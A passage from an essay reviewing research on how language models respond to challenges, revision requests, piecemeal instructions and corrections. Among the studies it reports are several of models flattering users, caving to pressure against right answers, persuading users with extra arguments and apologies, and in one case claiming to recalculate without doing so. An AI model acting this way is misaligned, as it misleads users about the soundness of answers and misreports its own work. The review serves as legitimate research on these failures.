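Users need a model that changes its answer when it should and not otherwise. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven widely used assistants by expressing doubt, appealing to authority, and making correct and incorrect suggestions. A model's willingness to change its answer did not by itself mean that it could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

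*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy was already common before preference training, the stage many researchers have blamed for it. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so it could learn to agree with users because people like being agreed with. The study tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On maths and medical questions, the models abandoned right answers under rebuttal most often at the earliest stage, at rates between 59% and 78%. After training on example conversations, the rates were between 51% and 61%. Preference training then lowered the rate in two of the models and raised it by about 3 points in the third.

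A model at the earliest stage of training has only learned to continue text, so some of those changes may come from instability. But the tendency to abandon right answers appeared before any training on human preferences.

### Recalculating or giving way

Current models differ in whether they reconsider or just give way when a user objects, according to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model a question, its own earlier answer and one line from a user, and asked it to answer again. They also ran the same conversation without the user's line, and measured the line's effect as the difference in how often the answer changed.

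On 240 short moral stories, the models that changed their answers most when the user stated the opposite opinion were mostly not the ones that changed them most when the user only disputed the answer. A fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points over the comparison, while a mild dispute raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the dispute 22. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5. Across ten of the models, the effect of the mild dispute was about 37 points larger on stories where the model had given different answers when asked repeatedly than on stories where it had always given the same answer. Much of the effect of a bare challenge is therefore on answers that already varied.

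Moral stories have no agreed answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models an arithmetic task. Each model had to track two counters through many rounds of calculation and judge whether one of them ended above a certain number.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it. Under most of the polite challenges, it did so in 70–91% of replies, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. After a mild dispute, the share of wrong answers it abandoned was 65 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it abandoned. The user's challenge prompted Sonnet to do the calculations itself.

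By contrast, when the user expressed the opposite opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. In one conversation, it had followed 54 rounds correctly. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a wrong value.

These results are evidence that a model's improvement after a challenge that adds no information need not come from the user. They also show that a changed answer is weak evidence that a model checked its work, since a user who saw only the final replies might think both models had done so.

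### A model that defended its answer

Challenging a model's answer sometimes produces a more forceful defence of it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics in support of it. When they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same.

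GPT-3.5 had also apologised, but then changed its answer. The task may explain part of the difference, because a recommendation about brands has no option (c) to switch to. The consultants also often asked for clarification or justification, and a model can provide that by writing more arguments for the same conclusion.

In the two-state model, a chatbot that never changes its answer has *a* and *b* both equal to zero, so challenging it doesn't change its accuracy. The model leaves out the effect on the user, who is given more reasons to believe an answer that may be wrong.

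Chatbots vary widely in how often they abandon a right answer when given a counterargument. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports a gap of 80 percentage points between models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters abandoned right answers on 97.3% of questions, while GPT-5.1 was among the more stable models. Making the arguments longer changed these rates by at most 10.5 points.

### Twelve versions of the same answer

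Unlike "Are you sure?", "Improve this" asks for a new version without suggesting that the old one is wrong. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested the effect of repeating such requests. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Llama 3.1, 50 tasks in each of three subjects (scientific ideas, programming and very hard mathematics) and asked for eleven revisions of each answer. Some instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"). Others specified a goal, such as faster code, more practical ideas or a fuller explanation of each step in a proof.

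In programming, the first version was usually the best. In one set of runs, Claude's first programs passed the tests on 90% of the tasks, and the pass rates of the stronger models often dropped to nearly zero by the fourth version. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Asking for a specific improvement didn't keep the code correct, though it could help with the quality requested. For example, one model's code became more readable when the instruction asked for readability.

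The design probably exaggerates the damage. After the first answer, each model saw only its latest version and the instruction to revise it, not the original problem, so it couldn't check whether a change broke one of the requirements. In an ordinary conversation it could have checked, because the problem stays in the context.

Revision helped in mathematics, where Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% when averaged over all the instructions. "Elaborate on each step with more detail" worked best, and Claude's final accuracy with it was 76%. That instruction directs the model's work but adds no information about the problem, so if the gain is real, it came from the model's own further working.

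One reason for doubt is that Llama's score rose from 6.9% on average to 82% with the same instruction, which is hard to believe for such a small model on problems this difficult. A Gemini model with access to the reference answers did the grading, and even at the end it gave Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10. Results also varied more between the vague instructions than their meanings would suggest. Llama finished at about 34% with "improve", 44% with "make it better" and no more than 16% with "refine".

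### Moving the second look inside the model

Developers can train a model on exchanges in which it answers, is asked to try again, and is rewarded if its second answer is right. The aim is to raise *b* without raising *a*. If every exchange starts with a wrong answer, the model can get the reward by treating "try again" as an instruction to change its answer, and it will then change right answers too. The training therefore also needs exchanges in which the best response is to keep the first answer. Javaji and colleagues mention a method called ARIES, which repeatedly collects a model's refined answers and trains the model to prefer the better ones. It reportedly produced large gains in mathematics and other tasks.

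Reasoning models don't need a challenge to recheck their work. Their training rewards right answers reached through long working, which reinforces any habit that makes right answers more likely, including going back over a doubtful step. The phrases "wait" and "let me check", which Lu and colleagues counted, mark this kind of rechecking. Huang and Zhang ran most of their models, including Sonnet 4.6, with this kind of reasoning switched off, so Sonnet did after a challenge what a reasoning model does before its first reply.

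Suppose the model's internal second look has already raised accuracy to 95%. If a challenge still spoils a right answer with probability *a* = 0.15 and corrects a wrong one with probability *b* = 0.3, challenging every answer would lower accuracy to 82%. To break even with *b* unchanged, *a* would have to fall to about 0.016.

Training models to reason seems to make them firmer, but perhaps not by much. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that reasoning versions reduced sycophancy by up to 21.6% within a model family, while larger versions reduced it by up to 81.4%. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee a firmer reply. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a way to detect cases in which a model's reasoning still reaches the right answer but its reply gives in to the user.

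"Think step by step" is now much less useful for the same reason. The phrase became popular because it made models write out working they would otherwise have skipped, and reasoning models now do that without being told. It may still matter when reasoning is switched off. Sonnet's 15% suggests that a model in that mode can skip calculations it is able to do, and asking for the working in the first message would avoid the hint of disapproval that comes with a challenge.

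Telling a model to think step by step has not protected it well against pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku had that instruction and still dropped 30 points when told "You are wrong." *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested the same kind of prompt, and another that told models to reflect before revising, in a setting where the pressure came from other models' answers. Unanimous wrong answers swayed models much more than unanimous right answers did, and neither prompt reliably reduced the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones.

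## Stating the request more fully

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a lasagne recipe, gets one with beef, and replies that the recipe must be vegan. The second recipe is better for this user because of that reply. The first recipe doesn't show that the chatbot couldn't write a vegan one, because the first message didn't ask for it.

Suppose instead that the user asks for a vegan recipe at the start, gets one with a sauce that won't thicken, and replies that the sauce needs cornflour. The chatbot already had all the information a good cook would need, so the user has supplied part of the solution.

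When a user adds a requirement, it changes which answers are right, whereas giving part of a solution makes a right answer easier to reach without changing which ones are right. Only needing part of the solution counts against the model, because even the best cook would have to be told that the guests are vegan. Kambhampati's question about whether a prompt adds knowledge of the problem doesn't separate these two kinds of help. His planning tests didn't require that distinction, because the first prompt stated the whole goal.

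People often seem to write again because their first request left out a requirement. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report. When a researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% had left out a limit such as a period or a place, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. However, three people are a small sample.

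Technical terms are hard to classify. A user who replaces "pain relievers" with the name of a class of drugs has stated the request more precisely, but knowing the right term is also a good part of finding the right papers in a literature search.

Incomplete questions also affect tests of first answers. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to flag underspecified questions in several widely used benchmarks. It flagged between 16% and just over half of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Models answered more accurately when the questions were written out in full, with the accepted answers unchanged. The researchers treat this gain as an upper bound because some of it may come from added details that point towards the accepted answer.

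### Requirements the user discovers later

Sometimes users don't know what they want until they see a draft. Someone asks for a wedding speech, reads three paragraphs of jokes, and realises that they want something sincere. The chatbot couldn't have known this and might not have found out by asking, so even the rejected draft was useful.

Improvement after a fuller request can be misleading evidence in two ways. First, the user may change the requirement to suit what the chatbot can do. Someone who wanted a funny speech, got four unfunny ones and then decided that sincerity was better all along has lowered the standard, so the "improvement" is partly a change of target. Second, when a task has a fixed right answer, an apparent requirement can give the model information about that answer. This happens if a user rejects a wrong answer to a sum and says they were hoping for an even number.

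### Guessing instead of asking

A common complaint is that the chatbot should have asked a clarifying question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of request that might call for one. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, and a careful reader can see them in the request itself. An underspecified request is clear about the problem but leaves out a fact needed to solve it, such as a child's weight in a question about a dose of medicine. A missing fact is harder to notice, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption the user never sees.

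In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One of the ambiguous questions was who played Annie, a part that different actresses have played in different films. The models typically gave an answer in over 95% of their replies, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%.

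Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so if they had acted on these judgements, they would have asked users needless questions. The prompt told the models to answer directly, and the models were old ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

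Newer models still have trouble with this. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three research agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and even when they noticed, they often went ahead without asking. Their reports scored lower against the original questions, though some of that drop was unavoidable because the agents had never seen the missing requirements. The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as they did when the agents had the full questions.

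Asking questions has drawbacks too. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing details and a simulated user who could supply them. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked too much 38% of the time, and the Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, further questions often didn't improve the result and sometimes made it worse, while taking up more of the user's time.

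A guess is therefore often reasonable. Most people who ask for lasagne will accept beef, and the rest can object in one short message. Guessing a child's weight to work out a dose is much less reasonable. A chatbot that doesn't ask for the weight is at fault, but that is a different fault from being unable to work out the dose.

### The same prompts on two image models

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a better result comes from the user's wording and how much from the model. They used programs that turn a written description into a picture. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and analysed the results of 1,893, who had written 18,560 usable prompts.

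Each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it by describing it. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, without telling them which they had. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. The best-performing fifth of participants earned $8 on top of the basic $4. The image models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to be a complete request. Since only the participant could see the target, the prompts consisted almost entirely of requirements.

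A separate program scored how similar each picture was to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and more often built on their previous prompt instead of starting over.

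That comparison mixes two causes, because the DALL-E 3 group had both a better model and different prompts. So the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. The table gives average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

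Only the model changes along the top row, so the difference there is the model's contribution, 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The rest comes from the change in prompts down the right-hand column, where the model stays the same. People were randomly assigned to models, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled to begin with. The difference between their prompts therefore came from what they learned by using the model they were given.

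However, the near-even split depends on which change is counted first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 and the change of model then adds 0.0144, so the prompts' share is about 12%. More than a third of the improvement appeared only when both the prompts and the model changed, so it makes little sense to assign that part to either one alone.

This is a problem for the idea that the improvement comes from the user. If the longer prompts were enough to produce better images, they should have helped on the older model too. They gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, presumably because it couldn't draw much of the extra detail. How much a user's effort helps depends on what the model can do with it, so there is no fixed user contribution to subtract from a result.

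Jahani and colleagues express this in a simple formula for quality:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's ability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. With no effort, quality is zero however good the model is, which makes sense when only the user knows what the picture should look like. If s = 1 and the user doubles x from 2 to 4, quality rises by 0.15 for a weak model (θ = 0.1), by 0.23 for a middling one (θ = 0.5) and by 0.12 for the best possible one (θ = 1). So extra effort raises quality most for middling models, which can use the added detail but still need it. But the formula is an assumption, and one prediction the researchers drew from it, that skilled users would gain more by changing their prompts, didn't show up in the data.

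The 51% also needs careful reading. It is a share of the gain from moving to a newer model, not of the quality of a finished picture, and people in both groups were reprompting throughout. These are old image models, and the experiment covered only one upgrade. The separation wasn't perfect either. OpenAI's system normally had GPT-4 rewrite prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, and although the researchers instructed it not to in the main comparison, it still altered 59% of them. (With the rewriting left on, DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58%.)

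### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The people in that experiment sent a complete request each time. In a chat, users tend to add requirements one message at a time, and models handle this badly.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

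Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each arrangement, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole, averaging the percentage drops across tasks, and some drops were much larger. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in mathematics and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

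The rewording involved in splitting the instructions wasn't the main cause, because the models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in a single message. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models could often still do the task, but much less dependably. The score that a model reached in its best tenth of runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled.

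The scoring even favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best answer, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the later conference version. Models still did worse over several attempts, with more information each time, than in one attempt with all the information.

The researchers attribute much of the loss to early guessing. The models proposed full solutions too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those solutions after the user had supplied the missing facts. A further experiment on four of the tasks tried to repair the damage by repeating the requirements. These are GPT-4o's scores:

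| How the instruction arrived | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole, in the original words | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 |

In the last of these conversations, GPT-4o did much better after the user restated the request, which an observer might credit to the user's persistence. But the model would have scored above 90 if the first message had contained the same information, and the final message recovered only about half of what the piecemeal start had lost. Even that partial recovery may overstate the value of restating the request, since the final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and gave it another try.

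So part of what looks like improvement over a conversation may be recovery from an incomplete first request. This only partly answers the critics. The user left out the requirements, but the model failed to start afresh once it had them, whereas a person who learned late that the snowballs were melting would redo the sum.

### How newer models do

Newer models still lose accuracy, but less than earlier ones did. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop was 33% when Laban's team tested newer models, compared with 39% for earlier models. Some newer models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

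Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models. When instructions arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost 21.1 and 22.4 points, more than GPT-4o, although all four of the other models are newer than it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and used somewhat different tasks.

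To test whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble, they also replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier reply from the model replaced by "Acknowledged." The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. It rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 13 in programming, presumably because the earlier replies there contained useful work. Early guesses therefore explain some of the loss, but on most tasks they don't come close to explaining all of it.

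*ToolTurns* (2026) reports a fall for Claude Opus 4.8 from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. This is weaker evidence, since the grading model had no access to what the agent had looked up earlier in the conversation and may have marked down answers that reused it.

Training can remove much of the loss. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained a small Qwen3 model to answer at the end of a split conversation as it would have answered the complete request. Its score on split mathematics problems rose from 65.9 to 82.5, compared with 90.2 when it received each problem whole. It also improved on five other kinds of task not included in the training. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model reading the complete request, so the training drew on an ability the model already had.

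Until models do this reliably, Laban and colleagues advise users to put everything they have asked for into one message and start a new conversation. This also gives users a rough way to check whether a good result depended on their corrections. If the new message contains only the requirements, without the corrections, and the first answer is as good as the last one in the old conversation, the model didn't need those corrections.

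## Giving hints and corrections

Most corrections fall between "wrong," which usually supplies very little of the answer, and "the answer is 42," which supplies all of it. We can divide the credit for a corrected answer between the user and the model only if we know how much of it was in the user's message and how much the model would have got right anyway.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures a message by the possibilities it rules out. One bit halves them, so picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, or 2 bits for a four-option question.

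If a model picks at random from four options, and the user replies "wrong" until it picks the right one, the first "wrong" rules out one option and gives the model log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, of information. The second gives 0.58 bits and the third 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, which is enough to identify the right option. Any model that doesn't repeat an answer will therefore be right by its fourth try, even though the user has said nothing about the subject.

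Verdicts reveal much less of the answer when there are many possible answers. In the graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 had up to 16 attempts, and after each one the checking program either stopped or continued. The program could stop after any of the 16 attempts, so its verdicts carried about 4 bits of information. Specifying one colouring of 15 points in 3 colours takes log₂(3¹⁵), or about 24 bits.

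The 4 bits limit how much the verdicts could have helped. If a program that knows nothing about graphs replaced the checker and stopped after a random attempt, it would stop where the checker would have one time in 16. The success rate would therefore be at least a sixteenth of the rate with the checker. In general, b bits of messages can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^b.

Comparing 4 bits with 24 exaggerates the gap, because any valid colouring would do, and a graph that has one usually has many. For example, swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another. If 1 colouring in 17,000 is valid, as estimated earlier, finding a valid one takes about 14 bits. The verdicts supplied at most 4 of these, so the other 10 or so had to come from what GPT-4 did with the question.

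The number of bits in a message is only an upper limit on the user's contribution. A message that identifies one of 24 edges as wrong can carry 4.6 bits, so 15 such messages can carry 69, more than enough to specify a whole colouring. But GPT-4 did no better with those messages than with a bare "no".

Counting the bits in a hint also doesn't measure how much work the hint saves. "Try induction" is a few bits at most, but it could save a mathematician a week. A perfect reasoner would need no bits to colour a graph, since the graph already determines which colourings are valid. Only experiments can show how much a hint helps a particular model.

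### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and varied how much the next message revealed about them. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 demanding questions from real users, including programming tasks, mathematics and logic puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then spoiled each answer in four separate ways, by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a related wrong one, or reversing a piece of logic. For example, leaving out one condition turns a command that deletes inactive user accounts into one that deletes every account.

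For each spoiled answer, Gemini also wrote three replies in the style of a slightly lazy user. One was a bare "wrong", one pointed out the problem, and one gave the fix. Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Information in the message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 86.3% | 49.2% |
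| That there is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Of the answers the larger model corrected when given the fix, it would probably have corrected about nine in ten without any information. For the smaller model, the figure is about six in ten. The smaller model's repair rate rose by about 10 percentage points when it was told there was an error, 6 more when it was told what the error was, and 15 more when it was given the fix. Even with the fix, it failed to repair 19% of the answers.

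Planted errors are probably easier to repair than a model's own. The rest of each answer was still o3's work and often revealed the mistake, whereas a model's own misunderstanding can affect everything it writes. The larger model was also repairing errors that another copy of it had planted. Saying only "wrong" didn't always help. For one type of error, swapped causes and effects, it lowered the larger model's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

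Models did all the work in this experiment, including the scoring, except that human annotators checked a sample of the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether each repair had succeeded. Its agreement with the annotators was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected complaints from real conversations. They used a model to discard any complaint that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, which removed just over half. On 1,000 of the remaining cases, the larger model resolved 70% of the complaints without reading them and 89% after reading them. The smaller model went from 26% to 53%.

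These real cases are weaker evidence because agreement was low (kappa = 0.24). The scoring also favoured revisions that followed the user's complaint, whether or not the complaint was right.

Another result suggests that the corrections contained something the models lacked. The researchers took planted errors that the larger model had repaired only with the user's feedback. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the repaired and unrepaired versions without the feedback and asked which was better. It chose the repaired version only 54.6% of the time. So when a model can't find an error by itself, a similar model often can't recognise the repair either, and in those cases the user deserves most of the credit for the correction.

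### Is it the teacher or the student?

Users' hints can vary in quality, and models can vary in how well they use them. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated these two factors by pairing models as teachers and students. Thirteen open models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, each served as both teacher and student, making 169 pairs.

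The student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and a program checked every answer. After a wrong answer, the teacher, who was instructed not to reveal the final answer, described the most important mistake. The problems were olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, puzzles about unfamiliar languages, and grid puzzles from a set called ARC, which require working out a rule from a few examples.

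The researchers also tested the student models without a separate teacher. In one version, they responded to a wrong answer only by asking the student to revise it. In the other, the student also acted as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Problems | Retrying only | Same model as teacher | Best teacher |
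|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
| Programming | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC grid puzzles | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teachers, depending on the problems. Whenever students were asked to revise an answer, they did learn that it was wrong, but this gave them at most 3.3 bits of information over ten attempts.

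The comparison makes teachers look a little better than they are, because the researchers chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. In programming and ARC, some of the teachers' advice also came from the checker, which gave them details such as the first test that failed.

The ARC figures are the least reliable. One student, Gemma 4 31B, got about 11% of its first answers right in runs without a teacher and 53% in runs with one, even though the teacher had not yet written anything at that point.

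Cupiał and colleagues conclude that interactive performance depends mostly on the student. Differences between students explain roughly 80–96% of the variation in gain across the pairs, and differences between teachers explain 1–13%. These percentages measure how much the gain varies with the choice of student or teacher, not how much each contributes to it. If all the teachers were equally good, their share of the variation would be zero, even if no student could improve without a teacher. The gain also includes what each student would have achieved by retrying without a teacher.

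Models differ greatly in how much they improve, and a higher score at the start doesn't guarantee a larger gain. GPT-OSS-120B solved 69% of the programming problems at the first attempt and 87% after ten attempts with its best teacher. Gemma 4 31B started lower, at 58%, but reached 93%.

How much a teacher helps depends on the student. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 24.6% of the problems by retrying and 51.8% with its best teacher. GPT-OSS-120B solved 67.8% by retrying and 69.7% with its best teacher. The critics' comparison to a student coaxed through office hours therefore fits the weak model much better than the strong one. Models that were better at solving the problems weren't reliably better teachers, since in about 30–40% of comparisons the worse solver got better results from the same student.

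### Hints that give away the answer

Teachers who know the answer can write better hints but can also leak it. In most runs, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teacher neither the answer nor a solution. They then varied what the teacher was given, using four Gemma 4 models.

Giving the teacher the answer helped most on the language puzzles, where the share solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, compared with a rise from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC. In mathematics, it raised accuracy averaged over the ten attempts from 42.8% to 47.5%, and the full solution gave no further improvement. In programming, where the teacher already had test results, a reference solution raised the average only from 54.7% to 55.6%. The answer seems to help mainly when the teacher couldn't have worked it out.

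Leaks could account for part of the 27-point rise on the language puzzles. To measure them, the researchers had another model read the teachers' replies and flag any that gave away confidential information and made the problem trivial. It flagged at most 5% of any teacher's replies, and fewer when the teacher didn't have the answer.

A student that keeps failing gets up to nine replies, so its chance of seeing a leak can be higher than 5%. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, a student that received all nine would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one. The audit also covered only one student model, on mathematics and language puzzles, and relied on a model's judgement of what counts as a leak.

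A teacher can solve most of a problem for the student without stating the final answer. In one ARC puzzle, Gemma 4 31B identified the solution as a cross made of four copies of a shape, but it used the wrong flips for some of the copies. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the correct rotation for every arm of the cross, and Gemma then drew the grid correctly.

There are eight ways to turn or flip a flat shape, so specifying the orientation of all four arms takes at most 12 bits. That is far less information than the 17-by-17 grid Gemma had to produce, but finding the rule is the main difficulty of an ARC puzzle. The hint was a leak because it left Gemma little to do except draw the grid.

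In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) gave a tutor model school mathematics problems in 11 languages, each with a weaker model's wrong solution and the correct solution. The tutor model wrote a hint for each problem, and the weaker model tried again. They used a simpler test for leaks, in which a program searched each hint for the final number.

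The program found the number in at most about 2% of cases with the main tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, and in up to 8% with a smaller tutor. These percentages are of all the problems, including those the student solved without a hint, so the percentage of hints that contained the number must be higher. Hints that led to a correct answer rarely contained the number, which suggests that the students weren't just copying it.

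The search would miss a hint such as "multiply 6 by 4 and take away 3", which leaves the student only the arithmetic. The gains were also modest in widely used languages. With the main tutor, they averaged about 4–12% of the student's starting accuracy, so a student that began at 50% would end up between 52% and 56%. A second try without any hint would have produced some of that gain.

### When a good correction fails

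If only the user's information mattered, a model given a nearly complete correction should almost always reach the right answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback using the correct answer, the model's earlier attempts and, for some problems, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. Each model had up to ten rounds of correction.

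Detailed feedback helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only whether its answers were right. Most of the models' improvement came in the first two to four rounds. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the correct feedback, and on AIME even the best models finished 15–25 points short. On five-digit multiplication under unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20%.

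On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. So a model can fail to use even the 2 bits of information needed to settle a four-option question. Accuracy improved when the researchers made the models produce 25 answers and used a program to discard any they had already tried, but the models still fell short.

Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the mistakes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made at the end. In 63–100% of them, depending on the problems and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude hadn't managed to use it. Most of the rest involved poor feedback. The researchers found no explanation for the failures in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on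 different questions.

Calling these failures "feedback resistance" makes the models sound stubborn, but some may be simple inability. A model might correct its third step when told it is wrong, then make a mistake in the fourth.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, measured separately whether a model accepts a correction and whether it can reason from it. They gave models logic puzzles that are solved by filling in a grid. After each attempt, a program identified up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values, for example that the person in House 1 is Eric, not Alice. The models only had to copy these values, but three small models didn't always do so, and they did it less reliably as the conversation went on. By the end, they were also fixing fewer than one in ten of the wrong cells that the program hadn't identified, though they kept more than 90% of the cells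 they already had right.

Putting the correction into the model's answer worked better than sending it as a message. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5 7B started at 10.3% and reached 46.0% over ten answers when the corrections came as messages. It reached 69.1% when GPT-5-mini edited the wrong sentence, deleted whatever depended on it, and let Qwen continue from there. GPT-5-mini wrote part of the answer and chose where Qwen should resume, so the higher score doesn't mean Qwen understood more.

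Choi and colleagues also had 15 people use both methods to improve summaries of papers they knew. On average, they rated direct editing higher than sending messages on every measure, and above all found it less tiring. One complaint about messages was that the model repeated a mistake after a correction. A mixture of the two got the highest ratings.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

A wrong answer that stays in the context can make the same mistake more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The models had to write tool calls, which are short instructions to other software, for example to look up a contact. Gumaan measured how likely the models were to write a call that was bound to fail, before and after that call and its error message appeared in the context.

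The failed call's average probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models picked the most probable text at each step, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

To test whether the effect arises because such small models can't understand error messages, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral note that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83% of it to the presence of the failed call's text.

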